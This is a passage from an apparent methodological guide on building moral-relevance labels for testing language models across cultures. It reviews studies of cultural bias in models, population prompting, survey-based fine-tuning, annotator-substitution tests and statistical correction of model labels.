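Someone could accept all the evidence of skew and deny that it is a fault, because the populations that models resemble might be right. If educated liberals think caste has no bearing on what a person deserves, and a model agrees, perhaps both have understood something that others have missed. Support for this view could come from the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who argues in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that language models reason about morality far better than the average person because they have learned from vastly more text.

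*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for models' moral expertise. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the two experiments from an earlier version of the paper. In one, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations of moral judgments as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's on almost every measure, with no significant difference in nuance. All the raters were in the United States.

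It is easy to draw too much from this result, because three different claims sound alike.

The experiments support the claim that American adults rate the advice highly. Style may be part of the reason, since GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. In blind comparisons, people recruited online preferred the model's advice 59.6% of the time, MBA students 51.3% and ethics experts 55.5%. Only the online group's preference differed significantly from an even split, and the expert panel was so small that its true preference could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

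Ratings are weak evidence that the advice is right, for the same reason that a survey can't settle what is relevant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a reader judging quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. We would need some other standard of what is right to choose between a crowd's opinion of the advice and Appiah's.

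To show that the advice represents the people who rated it, researchers would have to compare it with what the raters themselves think. A member of population B could read a graceful reply about Robin's right to a home of their own, rate it as thoughtful, and still believe that the eldest child should have said yes. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that models are less aligned with non-Western populations.

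None of the three claims is directly about relevance labels, since the raters judged whole replies.

More generally, a model's skew toward the views of educated liberals isn't evidence of moral insight, because the text and raters that developers use would probably produce that skew whether or not those views were right. People's moral views also depend on where they grew up, so the origin of the model's views doesn't show that they are wrong. But the case for ignoring caste still has to rest on reasons, such as the fact that nobody chooses the caste they are born into. A tester who has those reasons can use them to justify the label directly, and the model's agreement adds little.

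A model's own judgment is also partly its developer's. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, argues that the company's judgments enter early, through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. Another company's model may give different labels, as GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.1 did on affirmative action. A tester who defers to a model is deferring to one company's choices at a particular time, which gives no one else a political reason to accept the result.

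This option is still reasonable for a pilot, or as a first draft for people to correct. It could also become more attractive if someone found a way to verify moral judgments independently, because people could then base their trust in a model on its accuracy, as they do with a diagnostic system.

### Matching the choice to the purpose

A tester can combine these sources, for example by using a local population's labels within limits set by law. The table lists suggested starting points for some common purposes.

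| Purpose of the test | Suitable target population or source | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a system that advises or moderates one community | The people it will advise and the people it will judge | How the sample was drawn, the percentage for each label, differences between subgroups and any labels overruled |
| Comparing models used in many countries | Several populations, scored separately | A score for each population, and which populations are missing |
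| Checking hiring or other regulated decisions | The law where the system operates, with lawyers to interpret it | The legal text, its date, and features on which it is unclear |
| Checking advice in a profession such as medicine | Practitioners from several traditions, and the people they serve | The experts' backgrounds, reasons and disagreements |
| Finding gross unreliability in any model | Features that all sampled populations call irrelevant | The populations, the agreement threshold and the number of features dropped |
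| Trying out a new test | An annotator model's labels, as a draft | The model, version and prompt, and a statement that the labels represent no human population |

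## Asking the model to judge for another population

A tester who wants population B's relevance labels but has only an annotator model can use population prompting, which means asking the model to answer as members of B would. This is the cheapest remedy for a skewed annotator because it needs no respondents. But a prompt can move the model's answers towards B's without bringing them close. It can also match B's average answer without reproducing the disagreement within B.

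### What the prompt asks for

Prompts that mention a population can ask for quite different things. In Robin's case, a tester could ask any of these:

- "What percentage of people in B would say that birth order should affect the verdict?"
- "You are a typical person from B. Should birth order affect the verdict?"
- "I am from B. Should birth order affect the verdict?"
- The plain question, translated into B's language, with no population named.

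The tester needs an estimate of B's views, and the percentage question comes closest to providing one. Role-play produces one answer at a time, and the answers may vary between runs for reasons unrelated to disagreement within B. When a user says "I am from B", the model may reasonably give its own opinion, adapted to that user. Translating the question isn't enough to identify a population when several countries share the language.

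Some evidence favors asking a model to state what percentage of a group would give each answer. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reviews a comparison of this method with sampling the model's answers and with reading its word probabilities. The stated percentages came closest to human surveys. Models could often describe a group's opinions accurately but failed to reproduce them when answering as its members.

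Naming a country usually helps somewhat. Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models near Finland, Sweden and Australia on a map of values, and also tried telling the models which country to answer for. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that this "cultural prompting" brought later GPT models closer to the survey answers of 71–81% of countries. It brought no improvement for the other 19–29%, and a tester can't know in advance which group B belongs to. An improvement may also be too small to matter. If 70% of B call birth order relevant, and naming B raises the model's estimate from 20% to 45%, the error is halved, but a tester who goes by the estimated majority will still record the wrong label because 45% is still below half.

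### Errors about purity, care and authority

The most relevant evidence is a study of moral values by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), published in March as *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* and presented in May as *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate moral statements from one to five. The statements covered care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They then compared the models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's population by age and sex.

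Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries. They underestimated equality and purity in most countries, particularly less Westernized ones. Their estimates were furthest from people's answers in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Tests with Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro gave similar results.

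Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and prompted the models in the respondents' languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The researchers found the same pattern using data from 63 countries and a different theory of morality, which describes seven forms of cooperation, including family values.

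An annotator model may label a feature irrelevant for people who consider it relevant. Suppose Robin's spare room contains the family shrine in one version of the case and a sewing table in the other. People who think that sleeping beside a shrine would defile it could accept the shrine as an excuse for refusing to let someone sleep there. If 60% of B take this view but the model underestimates their concern for purity and puts the figure at 35%, the majority label changes from "relevant" to "irrelevant". The test would then fail any model that judged Robin more leniently because of the shrine. In a Western country, the opposite error could occur if the model overestimates people's concern for authority. It might label a father's wishes relevant for people who would ignore them, and the tester would then leave that feature out of the test.

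This is an inference from general values to particular cases. The main tests also used models that are now several generations old. The human respondents took the survey online, so they may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their compatriots. If they also care less about purity, the models' true error is larger than the study found.

People make similar errors about relevance itself. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, respondents rated how morally relevant various considerations were, answering both as themselves and as a typical liberal or conservative. When they answered as a typical conservative, their average rating for concerns about harm was 2.46, while conservatives' own average was 3.43. A model that learned about conservatives partly from what other people write about them could easily pick up this error. The result is also a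 reason not to ask people outside B to guess B's labels. A tester could copy the study's design, with a model in place of the guessing respondents.

### Accurate positions, outdated changes

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, September 2026) gives a more favourable picture of newer models. The researchers asked four of them for a percentage for each possible answer to ten World Values Survey questions, for 40 countries. They then placed each country on Tao and colleagues' map of traditional–secular and survival–self-expression values.

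| Model | Error, no country named | Error, country named | Years behind latest survey | Share of real change captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 68% |

The errors are distances on the map. The average country is 0.40 from the map's centre, so guessing the centre for every country would give an average error of 0.40. All four models had a larger average error than that when they weren't given the country's name, but naming the country reduced it to roughly 0.20 or less.

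However, the mean error differed widely between countries. It was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries that the models placed least accurately. These places have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data is not an obvious explanation.

The models did much worse on how countries had changed. The "years behind" column shows how many years older, on average, the best-fitting survey was than the latest one. Since many of the latest surveys date from around 2018, a model's answer could describe a country as it was more than ten years ago. The last column covers the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, and every model understated that movement. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. Adding the year to the prompt barely helped.

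This study and Zewail and colleagues' study measure different things, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Each axis of the map averages several questions, so errors can cancel. A model that underestimates the importance of religion in a country and overestimates the importance of obedience could still place the country correctly on the traditional–secular axis. Zewail and colleagues scored each moral value separately, so such errors would show. They also asked for the average person's rating instead of percentages, and used older models.

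Still, the newer models seem to have different faults. If they badly underestimated purity, we might expect them to place countries too far towards the secular side, since purity and religion are related. Qwen did, but the other three placed countries slightly too far towards the traditional side. The largest errors have also shifted to East and Southeast Asia. This is weak evidence of progress on purity, because the map doesn't measure it. Giving the four newer models the moral foundations questionnaire would test this more directly.

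Even if the newer models do well on that questionnaire, relevance labels may be harder for them to predict. The World Values Survey's results are public, so models may have learned some of them in training. Nobody has published figures on how many people in each country think a shrine or birth order is relevant to a refusal to house a parent. A model would have to infer this from whatever else it has learned about the country.

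### Advice for a user from a named country

Models may also give advice that doesn't reflect what people in a country think, even when they can describe those views accurately. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one dilemma, which is close to Robin's case, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but the parents are ageing and the community says the eldest should stay.

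The design separates the effect of language from the effect of naming a country. Users from nine countries wrote in their own language, in their own language with a sentence such as "I am from India", or in English with that sentence. An American user wrote in English and named no country. Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country based on the World Values Survey.

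The advice was more individualist than the survey scores, with an average gap of +0.76. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85), and India's was +0.82. Only Japan's was negative (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

These figures depend on the survey scores, which are the weakest part of the study. The dilemmas match the survey questions only loosely. For instance, the score for the arranged marriage dilemma comes from a question described as being about divorce. When GPT-4o independently matched the dilemmas to survey questions, its matches differed from the study's on three of the ten. The question numbers also raise doubt, since the study gives the divorce question as Q45, while another study of the same survey lists it as Q185.

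The scaling also looks wrong. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on the divorce and religion questions, which cover four of the ten dilemmas. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. If Japan's true score on these questions were 4, its average over the ten dilemmas would fall by 0.4 and its gap would shrink from −0.43 to −0.03. The Japan reversal may therefore not be real. A stereotype is still plausible, though, and Daryani and colleagues also found that models placed Japan poorly.

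The model judges add more uncertainty. Their scores correlated at only 0.575, so each judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Both judges may also have the individualist leaning they were supposed to detect.

Comparisons between prompts are more trustworthy because they don't need the survey scores. The cleanest comparison is for Nigeria, where the survey language is English, so the "own language" prompt gave no clue about where the user came from. The advice scored 4.17 with that prompt and 3.78 after the user added "I am from Nigeria". The models adapted, but by only 0.39 points on a scale with a range of four. The overall figure of +1.85 for Nigeria includes answers to the prompt without a clue, so it slightly overstates how badly the models advised users whose prompts identified them as Nigerian.

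Switching between English and the user's own language, with the country named in both, made less difference. In the user's language, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's did not change significantly. The changes in Claude and Gemini are doubtful too, since neither is quite significant after correcting for testing three models.

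None of this shows how models label features. The eldest-child dilemma had no version with a middle child, so we can't tell whether birth order affected the advice.

### Changing only the language

A model could have absorbed a population's norms from text in its language, so translating the question might be enough to get that population's judgments. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o mini. They asked the model how justifiable each of 13 acts from international surveys was, including divorce, bribery and political violence. They asked in every language in which the surveys had run and never named a country. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the answers by the number of survey respondents in each.

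The model's answers varied with the language, but they matched people's answers most closely in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also made WEIRD countries look more similar to the rest of the world than they are. Most of this effect came from questions about personal matters, including abortion, homosexuality and casual sex, on which the model's answers stayed near the range found in WEIRD countries whatever the language. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the error, since one passage describes the model as stricter than people outside WEIRD countries, but the discussion implies that it was more permissive. The second reading makes more sense because the surveys found people in WEIRD countries more accepting.

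Results differed on other topics. The model condemned acts such as fare-dodging and tax fraud almost uniformly and more harshly than people did. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did. So a tester who finds that translation works for one kind of feature shouldn't assume it works for another.

Translation alone also does little to distinguish countries that share a language. Argentina, Mexico and Peru, for example, all ran their surveys entirely in Spanish.

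Giving a model a persona as well as a translated prompt may not help much. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on a moral foundations questionnaire and the World Values Survey. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting them in Chinese or giving them a Chinese persona reduced this tendency only slightly.

### High correlations that say little about countries

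Published correlations can make population prompting look better than it is. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of statements such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and "In Egypt, divorce is never justifiable". OpenAI's chat models didn't reveal these probabilities, so the researchers asked them for a rating instead. Many older models' scores had almost no correlation or a negative correlation with people's answers. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on a Pew survey.

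A second study by some of the same researchers, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), reports much higher figures. The researchers told models to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason step by step about whether the behaviour was acceptable there, and then give a score. GPT-4o's correlation on the World Values Survey was now 0.89, and Claude 3 Opus had the highest, at 0.90.

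The better prompt probably explains some of the improvement, but the two studies also treated missing answers differently. The first recorded "don't know" as 0 on a scale that starts at 1 for "never justifiable", which makes a country with many such answers look stricter than it is. The second placed these answers at the midpoint.

A more basic problem is that both correlations are calculated across every combination of country and topic, and ratings vary much more between topics than between countries. Suppose people in two countries rate two acts from −1 to 1, and a model predicts the same ratings for both countries.

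| Country and act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| First country, divorce | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| First country, bribery | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Second country, divorce | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Second country, bribery | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The correlation is 0.97, even though the model has captured nothing about how the countries differ. A tester should instead calculate a separate correlation for each topic, across countries. In this example, the model gives the same answer about divorce for every country, so the correlation for that topic would be undefined.

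The same problem would arise with relevance labels. A set of features that includes the weather and a serious illness will produce a high correlation for almost any model, because everyone agrees about both. In *EvalMORAAL*, correlations averaged 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, so even on this lenient measure, models scored lower for the populations where their judgments most need correcting.

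### Training on survey answers

If prompting isn't enough, a tester with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of examples. Czolgowski and Iyasele first tested Gemma 3 from the United States, Bielik from Poland and Qwen3 from China without fine-tuning them. They described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, asked each model to answer as each kind of person, and compared the answers with those of real people in the same category.

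The evaluation used a single question, which asked respondents to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30–49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10. When asked to answer as a man from this group, Bielik chose 5 about 90% of the time. Qwen3, the Chinese model, matched Chinese respondents worst of all.

They then trained Bielik on the answers that the five worst-matched groups had given to other survey questions. The training used fewer than 1,200 examples and took under 15 minutes. On the question about God, it reduced the average distance between Bielik's answers and those of the five groups by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five. This suggests that Bielik learned something general about these people, since the training data did not include their answers to that question.

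But the five worst-matched groups, which had all been American, were now all elderly Chinese people. Some change in the list is expected once the worst cases improve. Still, Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude from a breakdown by country that training moved the error to other groups instead of removing it. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Ramezani and Xu found a similar trade-off, in which training on survey data improved a model's estimates for different countries but worsened its general moral estimates in English.

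The content of the training data seems to matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study in which a model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese commonsense morality than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. This fits the weak results from translation.

Fine-tuning a model on relevance labels for B would require labels from people in B, which a tester could use directly in the test. Fine-tuning is worth considering only if the trained model can then accurately label many features that nobody in B has judged. The tester would have to check the model's accuracy on features held back from training, and check that its labels for other populations had not become worse.

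### Stereotyping, flattening and plain error

A model's labels for B can be wrong in several ways, and the remedy depends on which. *Stereotyping* means the labels err in a consistent direction for a given population and kind of feature, such as underestimating how much people in a region care about purity. *Flattening* means the labels lose the differences between people within a population. *Plain error* has no consistent direction.

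For each feature, let e be the percentage of B that the model expects to call it relevant, minus the percentage who actually do. Then

average of e² = (average of e)² + variance of e.

The first term on the right measures the consistent part of the error, and the second measures the rest. Suppose two annotator models estimate B's answers for four features related to purity.

| Feature | People in B | First annotator | Second annotator |
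|---|---|---|---|
| The spare room contains a shrine | 60% | 35% | 85% |
| The guest eats food the family's religion forbids | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The guest has just handled a dead body | 40% | 15% | 65% |
| The guest wears shoes indoors | 30% | 5% | 5% |

Both annotators are wrong by 25 points every time, so the average of e² is 625 for each. The first annotator's errors average −25 with zero variance, which is the pattern of a stereotype. The second's errors average zero with a variance of 625, so they show no consistent lean. A tester who reported only the size of the errors would miss this difference.

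Once a tester has measured the consistent error, it is easier to correct than plain error, because adding 25 points to each of the first annotator's estimates would make them right. Averaging over several wordings won't reveal the consistent error, but it can reduce plain error caused by the wording. Wording probably caused some of the instability that Khan and colleagues found when they steered models towards particular countries. Averaging won't remove plain error caused by ignorance of B.

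Flattening can occur even when e is zero. Suppose 80% of older people in B and 40% of younger people call birth order relevant, and the two groups are equally large. A model that estimates 60% for both is right about B as a whole but wrong about both age groups. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asks whether models represent human values or merely average across them. In a clear case of flattening, Bielik gave almost all the American men it imitated the same lukewarm view of God.

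More detailed personas can recover only part of the variation lost to flattening. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an analysis of several datasets in which traits such as age, sex and education together explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. Most disagreement is between people whom a typical persona prompt would describe identically. A tester who wants to preserve that disagreement should ask the model what percentage of the population would give each answer, instead of asking it to play one person after another.

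Outdated answers can look like any of these faults. If a country has moved steadily towards secular values, a model seven years behind will place it too far towards the traditional side, which looks like a stereotype. If values have moved in different directions, the errors may have no clear pattern.

### A rule for using population-prompted labels

When a model is prompted to judge for another population, a tester should never use its labels without a human sample from that population. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail similarly warns social scientists not to replace human participants with language models.

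The people in the sample should answer the same relevance question about the same cases as the model. A survey of their general values is not enough, because a model can correctly describe people in B as religious but fail to predict whether they think a shrine excuses Robin. The cases should also focus on features that people are likely to disagree about.

The tester should then compare the model's estimates for B with two simpler guesses, the model's default answers and the average for all the populations surveyed. If naming B doesn't produce smaller errors than either guess, there is no reason to use the prompt. If it does, the tester still has to check, for each feature, whether the remaining errors change any labels.

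Passing this check justifies using the model only with the same prompt, for the same population and for similar features. Good results for Iran wouldn't justify using the method in Thailand. The tester should also collect a new human sample if the population's views may have changed since the last one.

If a tester can't reach anyone in population B, the model's estimates can still help the tester decide which features to investigate first. The published test should describe these estimates as a model's guesses about B and exclude the pairs that depend on them from the score.

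## Collecting human relevance judgments and combining them with the model's

Whatever role an annotator model plays in a test, some of the relevance labels have to come from people in the target population. Since a verdict on one version of a case doesn't reveal which features people consider relevant, the tester should present both versions and ask about the difference:

- "In one family, Robin is the eldest child. In another, everything is the same except that Robin is the middle child. Should this difference affect how we judge Robin's refusal?" (Yes / No / It depends)
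- "In which family is the refusal harder to excuse?"
- "Is the difference enough to change your answer about whether Robin was wrong?"

Answers to the first question are the relevance labels. Answers to the second give the direction for a directional test. Answers to the third show whether the feature also changes the verdict; for population B, kinship doesn't change it when Robin is the eldest. "Should" is better than "would" in the first question, because "would" can lead people to predict how their neighbours would react.

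Asking about birth order may suggest to people that it matters. The tester can estimate this effect by asking about the weather in the same words. If 8% of people say that the weather should affect the judgment, 8% for another feature is no evidence that anyone really considers it relevant.

People often answer "it depends" because the case omits a fact they need. Members of B might say that birth order matters only if Robin is a son, or only if the other children have no space. The tester should then add the missing fact to the case and ask again. If many people still choose "it depends", the tester should keep it as a separate category. If 45% answer yes, 35% no and 20% "it depends", the majority label would be "relevant" or "irrelevant" depending on whether the tester counted the last group as yes or no.

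Plain wording also makes translation easier, since "make a difference" is more likely than "morally relevant" to have an everyday equivalent. In back-translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the question back into the original language, and the tester compares the two versions. This catches outright errors, such as "eldest child" becoming "eldest son". But a stilted word-for-word translation can still match the original when translated back, so the tester should also have about ten people from the population explain the question in their own words.

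### Whom to ask, and how many

In the earlier example, 80% of older people in B and 40% of younger people called birth order relevant, which is 60% overall. If only a fifth of the tester's sample is older, the raw share will be about 48%, and the majority label will be wrong. Weighting each age group by its true size brings the figure back to 60%, but a sample of 40 would contain only eight older people, whose answers would then count for half the result. Setting quotas in advance, such as 20 people from each group, is better. Where a norm varies from village to village, as the duty to look after parents does around Owerri, the sample should also cover several places.

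If 24 out of 40 people call birth order relevant, the usual 95% confidence interval for the population's share is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 40) = 0.60 ± 0.15.

The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so the tester can't yet say what the majority thinks. If the share stayed at 60%, the tester would need about 93 people for the whole interval to lie above 50%, and far fewer people for features on which nearly everyone agrees.

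Researchers commonly collect three to five ratings per item, but if 60% of a population considers a feature relevant, a majority of five randomly chosen members will still call it irrelevant 32% of the time. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) makes the same point about conversations rated for safety, some of which had 15 to 25 votes on each side. It also found that American and Indian raters differed, and that of 19 people who rated some conversations twice, 11 disagreed with themselves at least ten times. A tester should therefore repeat a few questions to avoid mistaking raters' inconsistency for disagreement between them.

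Comparing the models being tested may require even more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated the comparison of two models with human judgments and found that, on one measure of error, even with 1,000 items, at least 25 raters per item were needed. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to find the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. For 350 conversations rated for safety, the best number of raters was 40 or 100 on every measure that could distinguish the models, but for toxic comments, one rater per comment was often enough.

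Pandita and colleagues also warn against treating all ratings as independent when each person rates many items. Accounting for this on the toxicity data raised the number of ratings needed fivefold on several measures. If 40 people each label the same 200 features, the tester's 8,000 labels still reflect only 40 people's views.

### Testing whether a model can stand in for a person

Once a tester has human labels for some features, the next decision is whether to trust the annotator model with the rest. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items. Applied to relevance labels, it has four steps:

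1. Set aside one person. For each feature, calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as that person, and what share gave the same label as the model.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's rate, because human labels cost more. The model beats this person if its own rate is significantly higher than what is left.
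4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed with some prompt.

A model could pass this test and still be wrong about every contested feature. Suppose five members of B label 100 features and all agree that 95, such as the weather, are irrelevant and five, such as birth order, are relevant. A model that calls everything irrelevant matches each person on 95% of the features, while each person matches or beats the model on 100%. With an allowance of 10 points, the model still counts as beating all five people because the gap is only five points. The sample should therefore consist mainly of features that people are likely to contest.

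The test also assumes that the same people label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and recalculates how well the three agree. Agreement is 1 when the labels always match and 0 when they match no more often than they would by chance. A model passes if the substitution increases disagreement by clearly less than 10%. About 100 items were often enough.

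Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Even with each model's best prompt, only 47% of the model-dataset combinations passed, and whether one passed depended mainly on the task. On a collection of moral judgments about real-life anecdotes, agreement among people was 0.38. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45, while replacing one with Qwen3 14B lowered it to 0.10.

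A tester studying more than one population should run the test separately for each, because a pass on the combined sample can hide a failure in a smaller group. Omar and colleagues showed this with safety ratings from 13 overlapping American groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. A failure can also mean that there were too few data to show that a model was good enough, and with 13 groups some failures of this kind are likely. Even then, the tester has reason to use human labels for that group.

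Neither test suits features on which a population is almost evenly divided. If 60% of B calls each of 100 features relevant, two randomly chosen members will agree on 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²), the rate expected by chance. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, partly because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. For divided features, the tester should compare the share of people who call each feature relevant with the model's estimate of that share.

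### Correcting an average

A model that fails these tests can still help to estimate an average, provided that the tester measures its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines many model labels with a small number of human ones. The estimate is

the model's average over all N items + (1/n) × Σ (human label − model label),

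where the sum runs over the n items that people have also labelled.

Suppose a tester has 2,000 candidate changes to Robin's case and wants to know what share of them B considers relevant. Let 1 stand for "relevant" and 0 for "irrelevant". The annotator model labels 10% of the changes relevant. The tester picks 100 of the 2,000 at random and has a large sample of people from B label them.

| | Model: relevant | Model: irrelevant |
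|---|---|---|
| B: relevant | 8 | 16 |
| B: irrelevant | 1 | 75 |

B calls 24 of the 100 relevant and the model calls nine relevant, so the average difference is (24 − 9)/100 = 0.15. The corrected estimate is 10% + 15% = 25%. Its 95% confidence interval is

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

= 0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.1475/100 + 0.09/2,000) = 0.25 ± 0.08.

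Without the correction, the model's 2,000 labels would give an estimate of 10%, with a misleadingly small margin of error of about 1.3 points. High accuracy does not prevent this problem when the errors are mostly in one direction. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), model labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

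In this example, the 100 human labels alone would have given 24% ± 8.4 points, and adding the model's labels narrows the margin only to 7.6 points. If the model had disagreed with B on five changes instead of 17, the margin would have been about five points. Matching that without the model would take roughly 300 human-labelled changes. With a bad annotator, the method still gives a valid answer but doesn't save work.

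The tester may not want to use half of the human labels on changes to the weather. Egami and colleagues' method allows unequal sampling, as long as the tester knows each item's chance of selection and none is zero. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 changes concern family roles. The tester samples 50 of those and 50 of the other 1,600, so each sampled family change represents eight changes and each of the other sampled changes represents 32. If the human-minus-model differences add up to 30 in the family sample and 2 in the other, the correction is (30 × 8 + 2 × 32)/2,000, or about 15 points. Ignoring the weights would give 32/100, or 32 points.

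Each population needs its own correction. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the basic method is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that a single correction for two groups gives biased estimates when the model's errors differ between them. Suppose the model calls 10% of the changes relevant, which is right for population A but 15 points too low for population B. If A and B supply equal numbers of human labels, the pooled correction is 7.5 points, and the estimate for both populations becomes 17.5% instead of 10% for A and 25% for B. Collecting more labels would not recover the difference. Mozer derives this for the two arms of an experiment, but the same arithmetic applies to two populations. The tester should also keep the same version of the annotator model throughout, since an update could change its errors.

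This method corrects only the average. In the example, the tester learns that B considers about 500 of the 2,000 changes relevant instead of 200, but not which ones. Adding the correction of 0.15 to the label for a single change, such as birth order, would be meaningless. The tester therefore can't use the corrected average to decide which pairs belong in an invariance test.

To correct a published score, the tester takes a random sample of the pairs, asks B whether the tested model's answer to each was right, and compares the results with the failures recorded under the annotator's labels. For Model 2, which passed by ignoring birth order, the average difference would be about 18 points, so its 5% failure rate would become a 23% error rate. To correct individual labels, people have to judge the contested features directly. The tester can keep the annotator's labels for groups of features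 where a random check finds almost no errors. If people agree with the annotator on all 100 sampled changes to things like the weather, the error rate for such changes is probably below 3%.

### Keeping the disagreement

Even a corrected average or a majority label doesn't show which groups disagree. Suppose 100 people from group A and 50 from group B judge whether birth order is morally relevant, and 10% of A and 80% of B say it is. The pooled figure is 33%, so the majority label is "irrelevant", although most of B disagrees. Reporting each group's share separately shows this disagreement and requires no extra data.

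*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) goes further by modelling each rater individually. The system learns from a dataset of toxicity ratings to predict how each rater would rate a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws matching raters, predicts their ratings and combines these into a decision, and it shows who would have dissented. When 18 online community moderators composed juries, they chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default, and the decisions changed for 14% of comments.

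A tester could specify a jury of older and younger members of B and see how the label for birth order changes with the mix. But the jurors' votes are a model's predictions. Gordon and colleagues predicted individual ratings more accurately than a standard model did (an average error of 0.62 against 1.05), but they were predicting views on toxicity from thousands of earlier ratings. It is harder to predict what someone thinks of a kind of feature nobody has asked them about. The method is therefore most useful for exploring labels a tester already has.

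Two large public datasets, PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) and the newer Community Alignment, record which of several model answers people from different countries prefer. According to *PLURAL* (2026), a competing dataset, PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries and lacks diversity of values. Community Alignment is broader. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it, reports that 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi and Portuguese, and that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. *PLURAL* extracted 53,988 rows from people in India and 32,648 from people in Brazil, using only conversations that participants had started themselves about subjects that mattered to them, such as family or religion.

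The datasets record preferences between whole answers, so they can't supply relevance labels. Someone may prefer a reply about an ageing parent because it mentions the eldest child's duty or because it is kinder. Ten judgments also give only a rough estimate, since a six-to-four split is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The datasets are more useful for finding topics on which populations differ, which the tester can then turn into pairs.

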